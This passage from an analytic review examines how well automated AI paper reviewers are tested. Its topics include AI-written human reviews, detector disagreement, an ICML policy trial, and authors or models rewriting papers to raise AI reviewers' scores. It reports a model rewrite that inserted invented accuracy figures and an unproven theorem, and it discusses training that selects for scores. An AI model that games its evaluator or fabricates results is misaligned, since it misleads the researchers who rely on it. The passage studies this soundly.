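Baumann and colleagues checked the labels against 58 cases in which authors had accused a reviewer of submitting an AI-generated review. Pangram had labelled 50 of those reviews as fully AI-generated and two as fully human. This check doesn't show how often Pangram mislabels human reviews, and some authors may have run a detector before complaining. But an earlier evaluation that Baumann and colleagues cite found almost no false alarms on ICLR 2022 reviews, which were written before ChatGPT's release.

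A label marking a review as AI-written applies to its text, and the public record doesn't show who chose the rating. The rating is still human if the reviewer chose it and a model only wrote the prose, but if the model chose it, a test of an automated reviewer partly compares one machine with another.

A calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose real differences between papers account for 0.3 of the variance of one rating, and the reviewer's error for the other 0.7. An automated reviewer as accurate as one human would then correlate at 0.3/√0.475 = 0.44 with the mean of four human ratings. Now replace one of the four with an equally accurate rating from a model whose errors correlate at 0.39 with the automated reviewer's, the figure estimated earlier for two AI reviewers. The expected correlation becomes

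(0.3 + 0.7 × 0.39/4) / √0.475 = 0.53

With two such ratings on the panel, it is about 0.61. The target now contains some of the automated reviewer's own mistakes, and the reviewer is no better at judging papers than before.

Shared errors also distort estimates of the noise ceiling. When two of the four ratings come from AI, the panel members agree more, so the usual formula's estimate rises from 0.79 to 0.82. But the true ceiling falls to 0.77, because shared errors don't average out.

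A tester can look for this problem by removing the labelled reviews and repeating the test. Removing any reviews will lower the match somewhat, because smaller panels are noisier. For a fair comparison, the tester can remove the same number of unlabelled reviews at random in a separate run and check which removal lowers the match more.

Using only papers from before ChatGPT would avoid AI-written reviews but bring back the risk that models have memorised the decisions.

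The AI-labelled ratings in the recent data still help predict acceptance. On the 1,850 papers with at least two AI-labelled reviews and two other reviews, the average AI-labelled rating predicted acceptance with an AUC of 0.751, compared with 0.798 for the other reviews. The AI-labelled ratings also influenced ICLR's decisions, so a tester who wants to predict those decisions should keep them. A tester who wants to know what independent experts think of a paper has reason to remove them.

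### Reviewers who find the same faults

*Twice-Told Critiques* (Gusev, 2026) measured whether reviewers of the same paper still find different problems. A language model, GPT-6 Luna, listed the criticisms in each review and grouped those that pointed to the same problem. The overlap between two reviews is the number of problems they share divided by the number in the shorter list. If one review raises four problems, another raises eight, and they share one, the overlap is 1/4, or 25%.

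At ICLR, the average overlap rose from 12.0% in the 2026 round to 21.3% in the 2027 round. Reviews contained about the same number of criticisms in both years (7.2 and 7.3), but the number of new problems that a third review added to the other two fell from 6.12 to 5.46.

Both sets of reviews date from the discussion phase. For 2026, Gusev used a copy made ten days after the reviews came out, before ICLR reset them. If anyone corrected a careless AI-written review or its rating during the discussion, the reset removed that correction from the data that testers download.

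Gusev also ran two detectors of AI-written text, MELD and GigaCheck, on all the reviews.

| ICLR round | Flagged by MELD | Flagged by GigaCheck | Overlap of criticisms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 0.1% | 0.1% | 10.8% |
| 2024 | 6.1% | 5.8% | 8.9% |
| 2025 | 17.8% | 15.9% | 9.1% |
| 2026 | 44.6% | 16.5% | 12.0% |
| 2027 | 62.7% | 16.8% | 21.3% |

The two detectors' estimates agree until 2025 and then diverge widely. MELD flags as AI-written 39.5% of human reviews that a model has only polished, so its later figures probably include many reviews whose content is human. GigaCheck flags only 7.7% of polished reviews, but it missed about a third of the reviews that five language models wrote from the paper alone. The share of AI-written reviews could therefore have stayed level since 2025 or risen steeply.

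Overlap can be measured without a detector, but explaining why it rose requires one. In 2026 and 2027, two reviews that MELD flagged overlapped by 4.5 percentage points more than two unflagged reviews of the same paper. Similar wording explains little of this gap. When Gusev had a model reword older human reviews while keeping their substance, the overlap between them rose by less than one percentage point.

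Overlap also rose between reviews that MELD did not flag, from 10.8% to 14.5%. Gusev counts this as 3.7 points of the total 9.3-point rise and assigns the other 5.6 to flagged reviews, but this division does not show what caused either part. Gusev speculates that some reviewers take criticisms from a model and put them in their own words, which no text detector could identify.

A change to ICLR's review form may also explain part of the rise between years. The 2027 form asked for "critical strengths" and "critical weaknesses" instead of strengths and weaknesses, which could have steered reviewers towards the same main faults. But the new form can't explain why flagged reviews overlap more than unflagged reviews of the same paper.

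No human has checked the grouping of criticisms. Three other language models repeated the whole analysis on a smaller sample and all found a rise, but they could be making the same mistakes as Luna. Even in 2027, two reviews of a paper had only about one problem in common. Gusev measured criticisms, not ratings, so it is still unclear whether reviewers' scoring errors have also become more alike.

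### A randomised trial at ICML 2026

*Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of two policies at ICML 2026. One banned reviewers from using language models. The other let reviewers use them to understand a paper and polish a review, but not to judge the paper or draft the criticism.

The trial covered 16,877 papers whose authors accepted either policy. ICML moved a random tenth of them to the ban and left the rest under the permissive policy. Mean scores on the six-point scale were almost identical, at 3.31 under the ban and 3.32 under the permissive policy, and acceptance rates were 27.0% and 26.5%. Reviews under the permissive policy were about 7% longer.

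ICML also assigned some reviewers to a policy at random. On 940 papers with reviews from both groups, the average difference in ratings between the groups was 0.002 points, with a 95% interval from −0.067 to 0.071.

These results are good evidence that the choice of policy hardly affected scores, but weaker evidence about AI-written reviews, because many reviewers broke the rules. In an anonymous survey, 22.5% of reviewers under the ban said they had used a language model, and 36.5% of those under the permissive policy said they had used one in a way it prohibited. Among sampled reviews, Pangram classified 59% as human-written for papers moved to the ban and 37% for papers left under the permissive policy. The trial therefore compared two groups that both contained many AI-written or AI-edited reviews.

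From the published figures, the 95% interval for the difference in mean scores runs from about −0.02 to 0.05 points. The policies changed the share of human-written reviews by about 22 percentage points. If they affected scores only by changing that share, dividing the interval by 0.22 gives a rough estimate of the effect of a review being AI-written or AI-edited rather than fully human-written, between a drop of 0.1 points and a rise of 0.2. A large effect on average ratings is therefore unlikely, but a small one could have gone undetected.

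Sharma and colleagues did find a small effect in reviews from ICLR 2024 and 2025. They identified AI-assisted reviews by vocabulary and compared them with other reviews of the same papers. For papers without detected AI help, AI-assisted reviews gave ratings 0.24 points higher on ICLR's ten-point scale. On ICML's shorter scale that would be about 0.13 points, which the trial doesn't rule out.

The ICLR comparison controls for the paper but not the reviewer, so the higher ratings may arise because lenient or hurried reviewers are more likely to use AI. AI-assisted ratings were about 0.4 to 0.5 points higher than the rest when another human reviewer had given the paper a 3 or less, with little or no gap for better papers. One such review on a panel of four raises a weak paper's mean by only about 0.1 points, but this still makes the mean a less reliable target for testing whether an automated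 reviewer can flag weak papers.

Reviewers' errors could also become more alike without changing the average rating. The errors would then cancel less, and papers' mean scores should have been more spread out under the permissive policy. Their standard deviation was instead slightly smaller, 0.72 compared with 0.74. This is mildly reassuring, but AI help may also make individual ratings less extreme, which would hide the effect. In Sharma's ICLR data, ratings of papers without detected AI help had a standard deviation of 1.55 in AI-assisted reviews and 1.74 in the others. A more direct test would compare how strongly two ratings of the same paper correlate under each policy.

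### Papers rewritten for a machine

Authors also use AI. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6 Astra wrote all the text and code of Gusev's paper, while Gusev supplied the ideas and supervised. For tests of automated reviewers, the main concern is that authors will start to tailor their papers to the automated reviewer. Conference papers from a few years ago can show how a model rates work written to persuade people, but its ratings may be less accurate once authors have a reason to exploit its preferences.

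When Baumann and colleagues had language models rewrite 60 ICLR 2026 papers without any new experiments, scores from three AI reviewers rose by an average of 0.45 points out of 10.

Yang, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *No Hidden Prompts Needed!*, report a larger gain from revising only the presentation, with experiments, figures and numerical results unchanged. Scores rose by an average of 1.21 points out of 10 across three older models (Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5-mini). About three quarters of the papers gained at least one point. One paper went from a 3 to a 6 with the same two datasets and results.

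Some of that gain may be luck. Scores vary from run to run, and Yang and colleagues kept a revision only when it received better reviews, which favours versions that happened to score higher on that run. But when a paper's real weakness was a lack of experiments, its score tended to level off at around 5.0 to 5.5, so the models were still somewhat sensitive to substance.

Some authors will revise their papers to suit the automated reviewer and others won't, so its scores will rise by different amounts from paper to paper, which can change the ranking. A correlation measured before authors adapted could then overstate how well the automated reviewer ranks the new submissions.

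Wording alone can also affect AI reviewers' scores. *Style over Substance?* used a model to rewrite 504 ICLR 2026 papers in a more confident and a more cautious style, with instructions to keep the scientific content the same. All six AI reviewers gave the confident version the higher score more often, 1.3 to 7 times as often as the cautious one. Versions written in the style of native and non-native English speakers received nearly the same scores.

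Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the ratio of 7, rating the confident version higher for 40% of papers and the cautious version higher for 6%. For 21% of papers, only the confident version scored above the acceptance threshold. Claude's ratings also aligned best with human ratings in the same study, so a good result on the usual test doesn't rule out a strong bias toward confident writing.

The cautious versions, however, were unusually heavily hedged, with 13.6 hedging expressions per 1,000 words, compared with 1.5 in the originals and 0.8 in the confident versions. Most of the effect therefore comes from a penalty for heavy hedging. The confident versions scored significantly higher than the originals with only two of the six models, GPT-5.5 and Gemma 3. Authors who write normally may gain little by sounding surer, although unusually cautious ones could receive much lower scores. Adding that much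 hedging without changing a paper's claims is also hard, though the study's automatic checks found that the content was largely preserved.

### Whether better presentation is a real improvement

Defenders can reply that some of the higher scores are deserved, because clearer writing makes a paper better. Conferences ask reviewers to score presentation, and readers benefit when authors explain what their results mean.

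Baumann and colleagues accept that AI can help authors write better, but point out that their own rewrites targeted the AI reviewer's preferences and had no human supervision. They inspected five papers whose scores had risen by at least a point. Most of the changes were stylistic, but one paper had gained a section with invented accuracy figures and another a new theorem without a proof. These additions did not improve the papers, but they may have contributed to the 0.45-point gain, so the gain does not measure style alone.

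Aspect scores can help separate the two kinds of gain, because better writing should raise a paper's score for presentation and leave its score for soundness roughly unchanged. In *Style over Substance?*, the reviews of confident versions were more positive about presentation, but also about methodology, theory and contribution, which the rewriting was meant to leave unchanged. A clearer explanation could help a reviewer recognise a sound method, but a better opinion of the method is harder to justify when it comes only from removing words such as "may" and "suggests".

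Human reviewers also respond to style. *Style over Substance?* cites an experiment in which people rated the same research lower when its abstract was in non-native-like English. The gains from rewriting were all measured with machine reviewers, so they don't show that people would be harder to sway. But human reviewers' tastes vary, and authors rarely know who will review their paper. If a conference gives every paper to one model, authors can try out revisions on that model before they submit. Reviewing with a model that authors didn't test on offers only partial protection, because Yang and colleagues found that revisions made for one model also raised scores from another.

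Newer models may be less easily influenced. GPT-5.5's average scores for the confident and cautious versions differed by only 0.1 points. None of these studies tested GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2, so each new reviewer needs its own test with rewritten papers.

### When a machine rates machine-written papers

The gap between the usual test and actual use is widest when the papers are entirely machine-written. *LLM-REVal* (Li, Gu and colleagues, 2025) first ran the usual test on an automated reviewer based on DeepSeek-R1. On 100 ICLR 2025 papers, half of them accepted, the reviewer's scores correlated at 0.50 with the human ratings and matched 73.7% of the decisions. The sample left out papers rated between 4 and 6, which made the test easier.

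They then had an AI system write papers on the same topics as 100 human-written ICLR papers, predicting the results instead of running experiments. The automated reviewer, which had passed a test on human papers, still scored the machine-written paper higher in 66% of same-topic comparisons and the human-written one higher in 26%. Human judges did not share this preference.

DeepSeek models both wrote and reviewed the AI-written papers, so the reviewer may have given higher scores to a style close to its own. Predicted results can also be tidier than real ones, which could raise the score from a reviewer that accepts them as real. Li, Gu and colleagues attribute the preference mainly to writing style. They also found that the reviewer persistently underrated some human-written papers that discussed risks or fairness.

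Evidence from real submissions is more reassuring. Sharma and colleagues found no clear sign that AI-assisted reviewers at ICLR favoured AI-assisted papers. Across all submissions, AI-assisted reviewers rated AI-assisted papers 0.63 points higher than other reviewers did, and the rest 0.25 points higher. This 0.38-point gap shrank to about 0.10 points when the researchers compared reviews of the same paper, too small to distinguish clearly from chance. AI-assisted papers were more common among weak submissions, and AI-assisted reviewers were generous to weak submissions in general.

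Both findings can be right. Sharma's papers had human authors who used some AI help, and people moderated the reviews. In *LLM-REVal*, no person ran the research or chose the ratings. A preference that human involvement keeps small at a conference could still matter in a fully automated system.

### Scores as a measure of AI research

Lu and colleagues use the Automated Reviewer, which they had tested on papers by human authors, to chart the rising quality of The AI Scientist's papers. *LLM-REVal* gives a reason to doubt that such a test applies to machine-written papers.

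An undeserved bonus for machine-written papers cancels out in comparisons between versions of one system only if the bonus stays constant. A newer language model will usually write better prose as well as do better research, so the bonus could grow with each version. The gains from rewriting suggest that presentation alone could raise a score by half a point, or even a whole point. Neither rewriting study used o4-mini, the model behind the Automated Reviewer, so the figure for that reviewer could be higher or lower.

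To check, researchers could have the same model write up the results of the old and new versions. If the newer version still scored higher, better prose would be a less likely explanation. They would also need to confirm that someone or something had run the experiments, which a reviewer that reads only the PDF cannot do.

The problem is more serious when scores decide which papers to keep or what a model learns to write. Suppose a system writes 20 papers and keeps the one with the highest score. If scores follow a bell curve, that score will be about 1.87 standard deviations above the system's average. The expected gain in quality is 1.87 times the correlation between score and quality. With the correlation of 0.66 estimated earlier for Jiang and Ng's reviewer on ICLR papers, the gain would be 1.23 standard deviations. If the correlation among machine-written papers were only 0.3, the gain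 would be 0.56, although the selected paper's score would be just as high.

Training on such scores can still be useful. Li, Gu and colleagues found that both human judges and the automated reviewer judged papers better after revisions guided by AI reviews. But training repeatedly selects for high scores, and the easiest way to raise a score may be the kind of presentation change that Yang and colleagues found. Developers could have experts rate a sample of the machine-written papers and compare those ratings with the automated reviewer's scores. They would have to repeat this with new papers throughout training, because the papers change in response to the scores.
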